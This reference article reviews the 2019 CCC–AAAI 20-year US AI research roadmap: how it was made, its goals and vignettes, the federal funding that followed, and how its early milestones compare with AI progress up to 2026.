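# The 2019 CCC–AAAI 20-Year Community Roadmap for US AI Research

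## How researchers drew up the Roadmap and what kind of forecast it is

In August 2019 the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman published *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. The Roadmap sets out what AI systems should be able to do by 2040 and divides the work of getting there into steps of about five years. It also calls for the federal government to fund a large part of that work.

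The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a committee of the Computing Research Association, sponsored the Roadmap together with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The US National Science Foundation funds the CCC to develop research agendas. The AAAI is a scientific society of AI researchers and had over 4,000 members at the time. Gil, of the University of Southern California, was its president, and Selman, of Cornell, was president-elect.

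CCC began the project in the autumn of 2018 and asked AAAI's leaders to run it. The Computing Community Consortium (2020) said the workshops aimed to find challenges and opportunities that would "effectively inform future federal priorities", including research spending. The forecasts therefore come from people who were making a case to a funder, which matters when judging them.

### From three workshops to a final text

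Gil and Selman designed three two-day workshops. Marie desJardins and Ken Forbus led the first, on integrated intelligence, in November 2018. Kathy McKeown and Dan Weld led one on meaningful interaction in early January 2019, and Tom Dietterich and Fei-Fei Li led one on self-aware learning the week after. The workshops drew 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations. The participant lists include people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Capital One, but none from OpenAI or DeepMind.

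Participants held discussions in full session and in small groups, some on social needs such as cheaper healthcare and others on technical problems. They agreed on research priorities and wrote goals for 20 years ahead, with milestones along the way. The workshop leaders then edited a report of each event and circulated it for comments. Gil and Selman describe no vote or poll, so it is unclear whether all 91 participants believed in a given date or a few people proposed it and nobody objected.

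On 28 January 2019, ten days after the last workshop, the organisers presented a preliminary version of the Roadmap to more than 500 people at AAAI's annual conference in Honolulu. In *AI Roadmap is Presented to the Community at the AAAI Conference* (2019), CCC's director, Ann Drobnis, called the response "extremely positive". She singled out a comment by Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, an AI pioneer, who said that AI needed "an army of AI stars, not just a platoon". Khari Johnson, writing in the technology site VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* column, was surprised by how often the speakers returned to trust and to the understanding of human intelligence.

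Drobnis expected a draft in February and a final version in April, but CCC posted a draft summary on 13 March and the full 117-page draft on 13 May, with about two weeks for comments. The final text appeared on 6 August.

The summaries changed between spring and summer, mainly in their proposals. Wright's (2019) outline of the May version, in *Request Comments on Draft*, gave no size for the proposed national research centres. The August version specified about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students, with funding for a decade. It also gave ethics and the future of work their own headings. The opening of Gil and Selman's March draft described a need to make AI systems "fair and trustworthy", which the final text changed to "fair, explainable, trustworthy, and secure".

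The May outline listed "cloud-scale computing services" among the resources that researchers should share, and stated that breakthroughs in AI require large investments in hardware. The August summary omits both points. The body of the Roadmap still mentions in passing that progress in AI "cannot be decoupled from advances in computational resources", but none of the research goals depends on this idea.

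AAAI's quarterly, *AI Magazine*, ran no article with the Roadmap in its title during 2019, according to the contents listed in *AI Magazine, Volume 40* on dblp, a computer science bibliography. Gil appears in the winter issue in an interview about successful research.

### Three research areas and a shared picture of intelligence

Each workshop became one research area, with its own chapter of goals.

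Integrated intelligence means combining separate abilities in one system. In 2019 one program could translate, another could plan a route and a third could recognise a face, but engineers had no general theory of how to combine such programs into a system with broad competence. The chapter also covers adapting a general system to one person or organisation, and building open stores of knowledge that any AI system could consult. One goal for 2040 was systems that combine many components to reason in complex environments, with memories that last a user's lifetime and extend across work, home and leisure. Another was a repository of causal models, which describe what causes what, for everyday events as well as expert work.

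Meaningful interaction deals with AI systems and the people who use them. The voice assistants of 2019 could answer a short question but not hold a conversation that built on earlier exchanges. The goals for 2040 include long, personal conversations, communication through speech, gesture and other channels at once, and teamwork with several people. Trust is a major concern in this area. Users should be able to rely on a system in high-risk settings because it shows them how uncertain it is and lets them step in. It should also warn them when someone else is trying to manipulate them.

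In the Roadmap, "self-aware learning" means machine learning that can recognize the limits of its own competence, not machine consciousness. A program that has learned to diagnose patients at a university hospital may do badly at a veterans' hospital, where the patients differ, and give no sign of it. The Roadmap says that by 2040 every AI system should keep a model of its own competence and uncertainty, and should notice when conditions no longer match its training data. The same chapter says that every robot should by then handle objects safely and deftly in ordinary homes and workplaces, and physically assist people.

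The three groups expected builders to assemble intelligence from modules, and this view runs through most of the goals. In the first milestone of the first chapter, engineers list the abilities a system needs, then select and configure "appropriate off-the-shelf components". The modules would draw on explicit knowledge bases, which store facts in a form that a program can search and reason over. The Roadmap estimates that everyday cultural knowledge alone would need about a billion facts.

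The researchers wanted causal models because learning from correlations had proved brittle. A pattern found in training data can fail after a tiny change in the problem, whereas a causal theory such as physics still applies in places nobody has observed. They also wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic systems. Their example is the word "duck", which a neural network might store as a list of 300 numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, which is very useful for translation, but no single number represents the fact that a duck is a bird. A symbolic system records that fact explicitly and can reason from it. The researchers hoped a hybrid would be as accurate as the neural network and easier for people to interpret.

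None of this was eccentric in 2019. The milestones describe a machine assembled from components, which now looks like the most doubtful part, but the Roadmap calls the best overall organisation of an AI system an open question and lists "homogenous, non-modular systems" first among the candidates. Today's large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text at great scale, are much closer to that candidate than to the assembled machine. The match is loose because companies connect LLMs to search tools, stored notes and other programs, but a single network performs most of the functions that the Roadmap divides among components.

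This affects how to read the milestones, because some prescribe a method and others only a result. A five-year milestone on knowledge calls for the automatic creation of knowledge bases from text, images and tables. A five-year milestone on conversation calls for systems that can hold "an extended dialog over a single topic", by any method. If a neural network answers questions well without a knowledge base, the field will have achieved the purpose of the knowledge milestone without creating the knowledge bases it calls for.

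The Roadmap also assumes slow progress. It notes that speech recognition took four decades of mostly academic research before companies could sell it, and that neural networks took decades as well. It sees "no substitute for sustained effort" and expects AI systems to be far from general intelligence even at the end of the 20 years.

### How the goals are built, and one that carries numbers

The technical chapters all follow one format. A short essay describes a problem, and a stretch goal follows with three milestones under it. "Stretch goal" is the Roadmap's term for what a line of research should achieve by 2040. The milestones usually fall 5, 10 and 15 years after the start. In five cases, all in the chapter on self-aware learning, the last milestone falls at 20 years, which is in effect the same date as its stretch goal. The chapters contain 37 stretch goals and 111 milestones in total.

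Most of the Roadmap's milestones are a sentence or two of plain description, and few contain numbers. A typical one is that AI systems will weigh social norms and context when choosing how to reach a goal. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a given system does that. Only one set of milestones uses percentages, and it should be the easiest to check.

It concerns the upkeep of AI systems. Gil and Selman write that a high-performance system needs hundreds or thousands of engineers to build, maintain, tune and extend it, which is no basis for a personal assistant that lasts a lifetime. They want systems that look after themselves. The steps are these:

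| Years after 2019 | What should be true of maintenance |
|---|---|
| 5 | At least 20 percent of maintenance and extension happens through users' interaction with the system, not through redesign by an engineer, and the need for support staff has fallen significantly |
| 10 | At least 80 percent happens through routine user interaction, and staff are needed only for periodic maintenance |
| 15 | No routine manual inspections; staff come only when the system or its users call them, which is seldom |
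| Stretch goal, 2040 | Systems maintain themselves over years of operation, with little or no help from their designers |

To check the first step, we need to know what share of all maintenance users bring about. The Roadmap gives no unit for measuring maintenance, and the answer depends on the unit. Suppose a company's 1,000 engineers make 5,000 changes to its chatbot in a year, while ten million users each spend ten seconds telling it one lasting preference, such as to keep its answers short. Users did 99.95 percent of the maintenance if we count changes, but only about 1.4 percent if we count hours, assuming each engineer works 2,000 hours a year. The same chatbot therefore passes the ten-year threshold by the first measure and falls far short of the five-year one by the second.

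It is also unclear whether a stored preference is an "extension" of a system, or whether a user's thumbs-down counts as maintenance when engineers later use it to train the next version. The milestone does not specify which AI systems it covers. Even with agreed definitions, there would be no data to check the percentages against, because companies do not publish figures of this sort. The milestone is therefore no easier to check than the neighbouring ones that are worded without numbers.

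### The vignettes

The Roadmap also includes 18 vignettes, which are short fictional scenes featuring a future AI system. Five are about health, four about science, three each about education and business, two about social justice and one about national security. Most have a named main character with a practical problem: a woman with diabetes and a sesame allergy, a schoolgirl in Wyoming who finds insects in the family crops, a tenant who comes home to an eviction notice. The AI works in every vignette, even when something goes wrong, such as a hostile state attacking a city's evacuation system during a hurricane. After each scene, the Roadmap lists the research that would make it possible. The vignettes are meant to motivate that research, and it would be unfair to grade them as predictions. However, five of them do give a year, and two of those can be compared with real events.

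In the fifth vignette, set in the summer of 2031, a contagious disease carried by mosquitoes breaks out in the United States and spreads to major cities around the world. AI systems track news and social media to find hospitals with useful data. They work with human scientists to design experiments and run them in dozens of robotic laboratories. They use the published literature to work out which biological pathways the virus might disturb, and test the best guesses in mice. Scientists notice a link to a rare neurological condition and develop a treatment, while the AI systems identify how the virus acts and propose a vaccine. Within days, "the disease is under control". USC Information Sciences Institute's interview with Gil, *Glimpsing into the Future of AI*, uses this scene to introduce the Roadmap.

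A real pandemic began a few months after the Roadmap's publication. Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in mid-March. Pfizer and BioNTech reported in November that their own vaccine worked, and Britain authorised it on 2 December, nearly 11 months after the genome's release. That was extraordinarily fast. Design took less than a week of that time and most of the rest was spent on trials in people, so a perfect AI designer would have saved only a few days.

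COVID-19 was admittedly an easy case for vaccine designers, because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. Faster discovery would save more time with a less familiar virus. But the vignette skips human trials, going straight from mice to a cure, and leaves out manufacturing and vaccinating whole populations. Those are the slow steps, and better reasoning would not obviously shorten them.

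The vignette also fits badly with the Roadmap's own timetable. In it, AI systems uncover a new disease mechanism in 2031, but the self-aware learning chapter allows the full 20 years, to about 2039, for machine learning systems to discover causal models good enough for a scientific journal. Different workshops wrote the two passages, and apparently nobody reconciled them.

In the fourteenth vignette, set in 2040, a woman named Sue founds a company to make a drug for childhood asthma. A group of research hospitals has standardised its health records and added data from wearable sensors and sensors around the city. Machine learning has turned the results of tens of thousands of biology experiments into accurate simulators of human metabolism. Algorithms use all this to suggest causes of asthma and a few receptors that a drug might act on. Sue's company screens large libraries of molecules against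 those receptors, improves the best ones with machine learning, and uses the simulators to predict doses and side effects. A handful of candidates go into clinical trials, and all of them pass every phase, although the Roadmap notes that most compounds fail.

The first half of the story already has a real counterpart. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used its software to find both the target protein and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring disease of the lungs. *Nature Medicine* published a mid-stage trial of it in June 2025, with 71 patients over 12 weeks. Among those who took 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air they could forcibly breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on average, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. This result is encouraging and came 15 years before Sue's company opens, but the trial was small, with about 18 patients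 in each group, and was designed mainly to test safety. The vignette's bold claim is that good data and simulation will stop candidates from failing, and one drug in one mid-stage trial is very little evidence either way. Testing that claim would require the failure rate of many AI-designed drugs through the large final trials.

### What such a consultation can show

The Roadmap is good evidence of what a broad group of mostly academic American researchers thought was important and possible in the winter of 2018–19. The order of its milestones is also evidence of what they thought was hard. For example, they expected causal models at the level of elementary school science to come before those at high school level, and professional expertise to come last. If abilities arrive in a different order, some of the underlying assumptions were wrong, regardless of the dates.

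One weakness of the Roadmap as a forecast is that it gives no probabilities. If a forecaster makes many predictions such as "a 70 percent chance by 2024", readers can later check whether the forecaster was too confident or too cautious. When the Roadmap says that AI systems "will" do something, readers cannot tell whether its authors thought this was nearly certain or only a goal worth pursuing.

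The Roadmap's promises also depend on funding. The chapter on interaction describes what people will see in 20 years "if research is properly supported", and Sue's drug exists "thanks to 20 years of investment in AI". A missed milestone is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, because the miss could be blamed on a lack of funding. If private companies reach a milestone with their own money, that supports the Roadmap's technical optimism but weakens its argument that public funding was necessary.

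Many of the participants had an interest in the forecast because they worked in the kind of university laboratory that the Roadmap proposed to fund. This need not mean that anyone exaggerated, and the Roadmap stated openly what it was asking for. But a request for funding has to promise results that justify the money and show that reaching them still requires it. A timetable of steady progress over exactly 20 years suits such a request well, and the need to make the case for funding probably influenced the dates.

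To grade the milestones, the following sections count due dates from the Roadmap's publication in 2019. The 5-, 10- and 15-year milestones are therefore due in 2024, 2029 and 2034, and the few 20-year milestones in 2039. The Roadmap mostly gives 2040 as the date for its final goals, but the one-year difference doesn't affect any milestone that has come due so far. As of December 2026, only the 37 five-year milestones have passed their due date, although later ones can be met early.

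A milestone is graded as met if tests or everyday use show that systems do what it describes, and as partly met if they do so for only some of the tasks or conditions it covers. It is not met if the evidence shows that systems still fall short, and it cannot be judged if its wording is too loose or nobody measures what it describes. The grades are this reference's own judgement, not an official assessment by CCC or AAAI. The five-year maintenance milestone, which includes a 20 percent figure, cannot be judged.

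## What the Roadmap asked the government for, and what followed

The Roadmap's milestones depended on funding that nobody had promised. Gil and Selman asked the federal government for a "National AI Infrastructure", a large workforce-training effort and more money for ordinary research grants.

The infrastructure would include open platforms where any researcher could use datasets, software, stores of knowledge, robot testbeds and computing. Researchers would also run long-lived competitions and revise the rules every year, as they do in RoboCup, a robot football tournament. Gil and Selman preferred this to million-dollar prizes, which they thought produced solutions that don't generalise.

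The Roadmap gave a price for only two of its proposals. A national research centre would bring several universities together to work on a broad theme, such as trustworthy AI. A mission-driven laboratory would place AI researchers in a working hospital, school or similar setting, with the staff and data to test ideas there. The table compares both with the institutes that the National Science Foundation (NSF) began to fund soon afterwards.

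| | Research centre (proposed) | Mission-driven laboratory (proposed) | NSF institute (2019 call) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | About $100 million | About $100 million for research, with operations extra | Up to $4 million |
| Duration | At least 10 years | Several decades | 4 to 5 years |
| People | 100 faculty, 50 visiting fellows, 200 AI engineers, 500 students | 50 permanent researchers, 50 visitors from the centres, 100 to 200 AI engineers, 100 domain experts and staff | No fixed number |

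Gil and Selman did not say how many centres or laboratories they wanted, so the total cost of their request cannot be calculated. One centre would cost $1 billion over ten years.

The training proposals had no budget either. They included AI lessons in schools, fellowships to keep new PhDs in universities, and retraining for technical workers whose jobs were disappearing. Gil and Selman insisted that the new programmes "cannot come at the expense of existing programs", and they wanted to expand existing grants too.

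### The argument from big science

The precedents for spending on this scale were Apollo, the Human Genome Project and LIGO, the American observatories that first detected gravitational waves in 2015. Gil, Selman and colleagues (2019) gave the reasoning in *Developing a 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US*, the slides for the January town hall in Honolulu. Ambitious AI research needs many kinds of expertise and an expensive working environment, which one professor's grant cannot cover. Companies can provide that environment, so professors leave to join them. Physicists and astronomers had faced a similar cost problem and solved it by sharing instruments.

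The comparison is only partly apt. Apollo and the sequencing of the human genome each had a clear endpoint, whereas the Roadmap's many goals have no common one. LIGO's tunnels stay useful for decades, but AI chips are outdated within several years, so a centre would have to keep replacing its main instrument.

The genome project is a better precedent for openness. A private company, Celera, was sequencing the same genome, and the public project made sure that anyone could use the result. Gil and Selman worried about companies similarly restricting access to AI resources. Google's Knowledge Graph, its private store of facts, held about a billion entities and 70 billion assertions about them, and outside researchers had little or no access to it.

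The Roadmap also pointed to foreign competitors, reporting that Germany had allocated €3 billion to AI and France €1.5 billion, and that China planned at least four centres at $50 million a year each and a national laboratory at $1 billion a year.

### Reception

Press coverage in 2019 seems to have been light, and it focused more on the imagined future than on the budget. VentureBeat's article on the draft that spring led with personal assistants that would do chores and keep old people company, and it gave the proposal for national laboratories one sentence near the end.

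The town-hall slides reached the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. They are among the commission's files, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Their presence there does not prove that anyone acted on them. The commission's own proposal, in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), was far larger. It called for a new national technology foundation whose budget would reach $20 billion a year, and it too warned against taking the money from NSF.

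In February 2020 Selman and Daniel Lopresti, a member of the Roadmap's steering committee, presented it to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Seattle. Gil could not attend, so Selman gave her talk. Douglas (2020), in *CCC @ AAAS 2020*, recorded Gil's forecast that AI systems would independently reproduce major findings from scientific papers by 2030, work as research assistants by 2035 and perhaps be co-authors by 2040. An audience member asked how the field would meet its growing need for computing. Selman answered, correctly, that processors need not get faster if enough of them work in parallel, but his answer did not address who would pay for them.

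Most of the later policy documents that cite the Roadmap come from its sponsors. For example, *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* (2020), from the Computing Research Association (CRA), introduced NSF's announcement of the first institutes by citing the Roadmap's request for national centres.

Nobody seems to have published a full critique of the Roadmap. The most relevant objection came from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that doesn't mention Gil or Selman. He published it on 13 March 2019, the day CCC posted the draft summary. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing had repeatedly beaten systems into which researchers built their own knowledge. If he is right, the Roadmap put too much weight on stores of knowledge and too little on computing.

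### The NSF institutes

On 8 October 2019, two months after the Roadmap's release, NSF and four federal departments invited bids for National AI Research Institutes. The evidence of the Roadmap's influence is stronger for this programme than for any other. The call, NSF (2019), refers to a national research plan that was "informed by visioning activities in the scientific community". Two NSF officials announced the programme in emails preserved in UC Davis' *NSF news*. Erwin Gianchandani wrote that it came "on the heels of a recent community visioning effort for AI research", and Henry Kautz thanked the scientific community for helping to shape it. Douglas said that the call cited the Roadmap.

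Both officials belonged to the same professional community as the Roadmap's organisers. The town-hall slides list them among the government's leaders on AI, and Kautz was a former president of AAAI. Some of the call's research questions also match the Roadmap's, such as how to learn causes rather than correlations and how to combine neural networks with symbols. That match is weaker evidence of the Roadmap's influence than it looks, because Kautz had long been interested in combining neural networks with symbols.

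The programme probably did not originate with the Roadmap. Five agencies are unlikely to have agreed on a call of this size in two months, and a presidential order on AI and the updated national plan both came out before August. The consultation more likely helped NSF justify the institutes and choose their themes.

The Roadmap did not persuade NSF to pay for anything like the centres it proposed. CCC saw this immediately. In *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*, Wright (2019) called NSF's institutes "considerably less ambitious" than the Roadmap's centres but hoped they might be a "down-payment".

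The number of institutes grew from seven in 2020 to the 29 listed in AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), but the budget of each hardly changed. In July 2025, NSF, Capital One and Intel put $100 million into five institutes and a hub to connect the network, according to the AI Institutes Virtual Organization's *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO* (2025). If all 29 institutes ran at once on $4 million a year each, they would cost $116 million a year, slightly more than one of the Roadmap's centres.

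The institutes also did not get the decade of security that Gil and Selman considered essential. An institute must apply for renewal after about five years, and one of the original seven, AI2ES, failed to win it. Led by the University of Oklahoma, AI2ES studied AI for weather and oceans across seven universities on about $20 million. Its director, Amy McGovern, said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that the decision "destroys AI2ES". NSF replied that further awards were possible if Congress provided the money. Other institutes have done better. Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, reported that NSF renewed an MIT-led physics institute in June 2026 at $4.98 million a year, up from $4 million. The company also found no open call for new institutes.

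### The 2020 Act

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave the institutes a basis in law by directing NSF to support a network of them. It also directed federal agencies to coordinate their AI research. Congress passed the Act as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The Act set neither a number of institutes nor a budget for them, according to the American Institute of Physics. It envisaged $868 million for NSF's AI work in 2021, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025.

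In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2021 budget request, NSF asked for $868 million, up from the $465 million it spent in 2019. The White House had separately pledged to double civilian spending on AI research by 2022, from a baseline of $973.5 million in its 2020 proposal, AIwire (2020) reported.

CCC claims some credit for the Act. Wright (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, said that CCC and its parent organization gave "significant input to policymakers" drafting it. There is no reason to doubt this, but Wright is an interested party and does not identify any clause that came from the Roadmap. One of the Act's forerunners, a Senate bill, was introduced in May 2019, days after CCC posted the full draft of the Roadmap. Several groups were evidently asking for federal AI spending at the same time.

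### Shared computing and shared knowledge

The same Act created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give university researchers access to computers, data and AI models. The NAIRR resembles the open platforms the Roadmap proposed, but the more visible campaign for it came from Stanford University, where Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy called for a national research cloud in 2020. Li had also co-led the Roadmap's third workshop, and she later sat on the task force.

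In January 2023 the task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF instead started a pilot in January 2024 that relied heavily on donated resources. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. The new operations centre has a budget of $35 million over five years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The centre will run the portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines.

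NSF has added related programmes. In 2026 it announced $83 million for its shared data systems and, according to Bennet (2026) in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, $100 million for regional computing hubs, starting with ten. It is also spending $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker NVIDIA, on open AI models for science, which NSF says the Allen Institute for AI will build. This is real support for the open platforms, but the National Academies warn in *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* that the number of users and the cost of hardware are outpacing public investment.

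The Open Knowledge Network fared worse. The Roadmap called for a vast public store of facts to rival the private ones. The idea came from a federal workshop held in October 2017, so the government was hardly following the Roadmap when it funded a version. NSF and five other agencies spent $26.7 million on 18 prototype projects, about $1.5 million each. NSF has since archived the funding programme, but some work continues. HigherGov's *National Knowledge Graph Integration for Data-Driven Innovation* (2025) lists a two-year award of $4.1 million to the University of North Carolina.

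No federal programme appears to have created the Roadmap's mission-driven laboratories on the scale proposed. This may be the most serious omission, because the laboratories were meant to run the trials in hospitals and homes that ordinary grants rarely fund.

### Existing grants

In 2019, Gil and Selman asked the government to protect existing grants, which seemed like a formality at the time. In April 2025, the Trump administration began terminating NSF grants that it considered too focused on diversity. Government Executive reports that some of these grants dealt with deepfake detection and other AI topics. The administration then asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget by 56.9 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion. For 2027, the administration has requested $3.96 billion, according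 to George Mason University.

Even the budget that Congress defended has shrunk in real terms. NSF received about $8.1 billion in 2019, and prices have risen by roughly a quarter since then. AI now takes a larger share of a smaller total, which is close to what the Roadmap warned against.

### Companies and universities

All these requests assumed that industry and universities play different roles in AI research. Gil and Selman wrote that industry is "largely driven by practical, near-term solutions", while universities ask many of the fundamental questions. They predicted that without answers to those questions, industry's applications would bring only limited innovation.

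The Roadmap was right that universities were losing people and resources. In 2011, 41 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and 42 percent into academia, according to Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report. By 2022, 71 percent went into industry and 20 percent into academia. The Index's 2025 edition found that companies made nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Companies still make the leading models in late 2026.

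The claim about fundamental questions has held up less well. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017. OpenAI published influential work in 2020 on how performance improves with scale, and DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. None of this was near-term product work. The Roadmap lists DeepMind, with its roughly 400 AI scientists and 600 software developers, as an analogue for the institutions it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with its description of industry.

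Universities kept contributing. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley did much of the early work on diffusion models, which generate images, and academia still produces more of the most highly cited papers than industry does, according to the AI Index. Whether universities or companies do a piece of research now depends more on its cost than on how fundamental the question is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. One such run would have used up a proposed centre's annual budget, so even full funding would not have kept universities level with companies in building the largest models. That funding could have paid for much independent testing and for research that companies have little reason to do.

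### AAAI consults its field again

AAAI returned to these questions in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi of IBM led a panel of about two dozen researchers, who wrote chapters on 17 topics. One chapter covers the role of universities now that companies hold most of the computing power. Unlike the Roadmap's organisers, the panel also surveyed the wider field and published the results as percentages.

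The survey received 475 responses, 67 percent of them from academia and 19 percent from corporate research. Just over half came from North America. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 79 percent said that public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality.

The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and most worked outside the companies doing the scaling. The 76 percent figure also doesn't show how many expected progress to stall, because the sceptical majority would include anyone who expected rapid progress from scaling plus one new idea.

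## Conversation, knowledge and science: the milestones against tests and use

AI systems reached the Roadmap's early conversation milestones ahead of schedule, without the curated knowledge that several other milestones call for. The table grades 16 milestones of both kinds, six of which were due in 2024.

| Milestone | Due | Grade when due | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended conversation on one topic | 2024 | Met | Met | Public use of ChatGPT since 2022 |
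| Extended, personalised conversation on one topic | 2029 | Not due | Met | Assistants draw on saved facts and past chats |
| Changing topic, returning to old conversations and tracking intentions | 2034 | Not due | Partly met | Assistants can recall old chats, but tests found them losing track of requests |
| Memory that works across tasks and tracks uncertainty | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Retrieval works, but saved notes rarely record doubt |
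| Memory that combines sources, judges them and spots gaps | 2029 | Not due | Partly met | Research agents compare sources but miss key findings |
| Memory that separates firm memories from reconstructions | 2034 | Not due | Partly met | Research prototypes only |
| Reading a textbook, doing its exercises and preparing tailored lessons | 2034 | Not due | Met | Examination results and classroom trials |
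| Causal models of elementary school science, in use for decisions | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | LLMs have the knowledge, but not as explicit models |
| Causal models of high school science, for reading papers and supporting eldercare | 2029 | Not due | Partly met | LLMs analyse papers; the eldercare evidence is thin |
| Causal models for several professions | 2034 | Not due | Partly met | LLMs assist professionals without such models |
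| Open software that learns causal models, with uses in two fields | 2024 | Met | Met | Free packages, in use in biology and medicine |
| Causal discoveries fit for a scientific journal | 2039 | Not due | Partly met | Good hypotheses, but people ran the experiments |
| Automatic knowledge bases from text, images and tables | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Very large ones exist, built mainly from text |
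| Knowledge bases that keep growing and check themselves | 2029 | Not due | Partly met | Growth is easy, checking is not |
| Systems that build the knowledge bases they need | 2034 | Not due | Partly met | Agents find sources but usually write reports |
| Robust reasoning over up to a billion stored facts | 2024 | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | No agreed test |

### Conversation and memory

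Gil and Selman described the assistants of 2019 accurately. Engineers built them one subject at a time, such as weather or music, and programmed most of the context handling by hand. The assistants lacked the knowledge that "later today" probably means four or five o'clock for a business meeting but seven or eight for dinner.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years before the first conversation milestone was due. ChatGPT could stay on one topic for as long as most people wanted. OpenAI began letting it save facts about its users in 2024 and gave it access to their past chats in April 2025. These abilities are enough to meet the 2029 milestone, which requires only a long, personalised conversation on one topic.

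The 2034 milestone is harder because a system must also keep track of what the other person wants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this on 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They cut complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Performance fell by 39 percent on average. The models did nearly as well as usual when they got all the pieces in one message, so the rewording did not cause the drop. When the pieces came one at a time, the models tended to guess at the missing details, commit to an answer too early and then stick to it. This weakness matters because people seldom state everything they want at the start. Companies have since replaced these models, and the new ones may do better.

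Long-term memory has improved quickly. In *LongMemEval* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues wrote 500 questions about facts scattered through long chat histories, including some that changed along the way. Accuracy dropped by about 30 percent when commercial assistants had to remember information across many sessions. A year later, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) reached 91.4 percent on the same test with the system described in *Hindsight is 20/20*. It has separate stores for facts about the world, its own experiences, summaries, and beliefs that may change. This separation resembles the 2034 memory milestone, under which a system should distinguish firm memories from plausible reconstructions. But the test histories are far shorter than a lifetime, the Roadmap's goal for 2040.

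### Textbooks and tutoring

For 2034, the Roadmap describes an AI system that can "read a textbook, work the exercises" and prepare new material for individual students. AI systems can already do all of this. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies had perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and few textbooks contain exercises as hard.

Google tested the other parts of the milestone in 2025 with Learn Your Way, a program that rewrites textbook chapters to suit a student's school year and interests and adds quizzes. Sixty students aged 15 to 18 studied one chapter, some with the program and some with an ordinary digital reader. On a test a few days later, those who had used the program averaged 78 percent and the others 67 percent. The trial was small and Google ran it itself, but the milestone requires only that such a system exist.

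Whether students learn more from AI depends heavily on how teachers set it up. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and prompted it to take students through them one step at a time.

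*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised maths with or without AI help. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students with none, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. The Roadmap predicted that the difficulty would be making a machine understand the textbook, but getting students to do the thinking is now the harder problem.

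### Causes in the world and proofs in mathematics

In September 2019, a month after the Roadmap's release, the Allen Institute for AI announced that its program Aristo had passed a school science test. Gil and Selman had listed the institute as a small-scale example of the research centres they wanted. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that Aristo scored over 90 percent on multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's eighth-grade examination. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3 percent. Aristo combined separate solvers, much as the Roadmap envisaged, but most of the improvement came from solvers that used new language models.

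This was well above the elementary level that the Roadmap expected of causal models by 2024. But the first causal-knowledge milestone counts as only partly met, because it describes an explicit model of causes that people could inspect or reuse, and a program can answer exam questions from patterns in text without one.

Software that learns causal models from data is a separate line of work in the Roadmap. Free packages such as DoWhy and causal-learn existed by 2024, and researchers in biology and medicine use them. The milestone sets no standard of accuracy, so poor test results do not lower its grade. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested such methods on data from cells in which biologists had switched off individual genes, and found that they coped poorly with the scale of the problem. Methods that used the results of the gene experiments did no better than those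 that ignored them, although in theory experiments should help a great deal.

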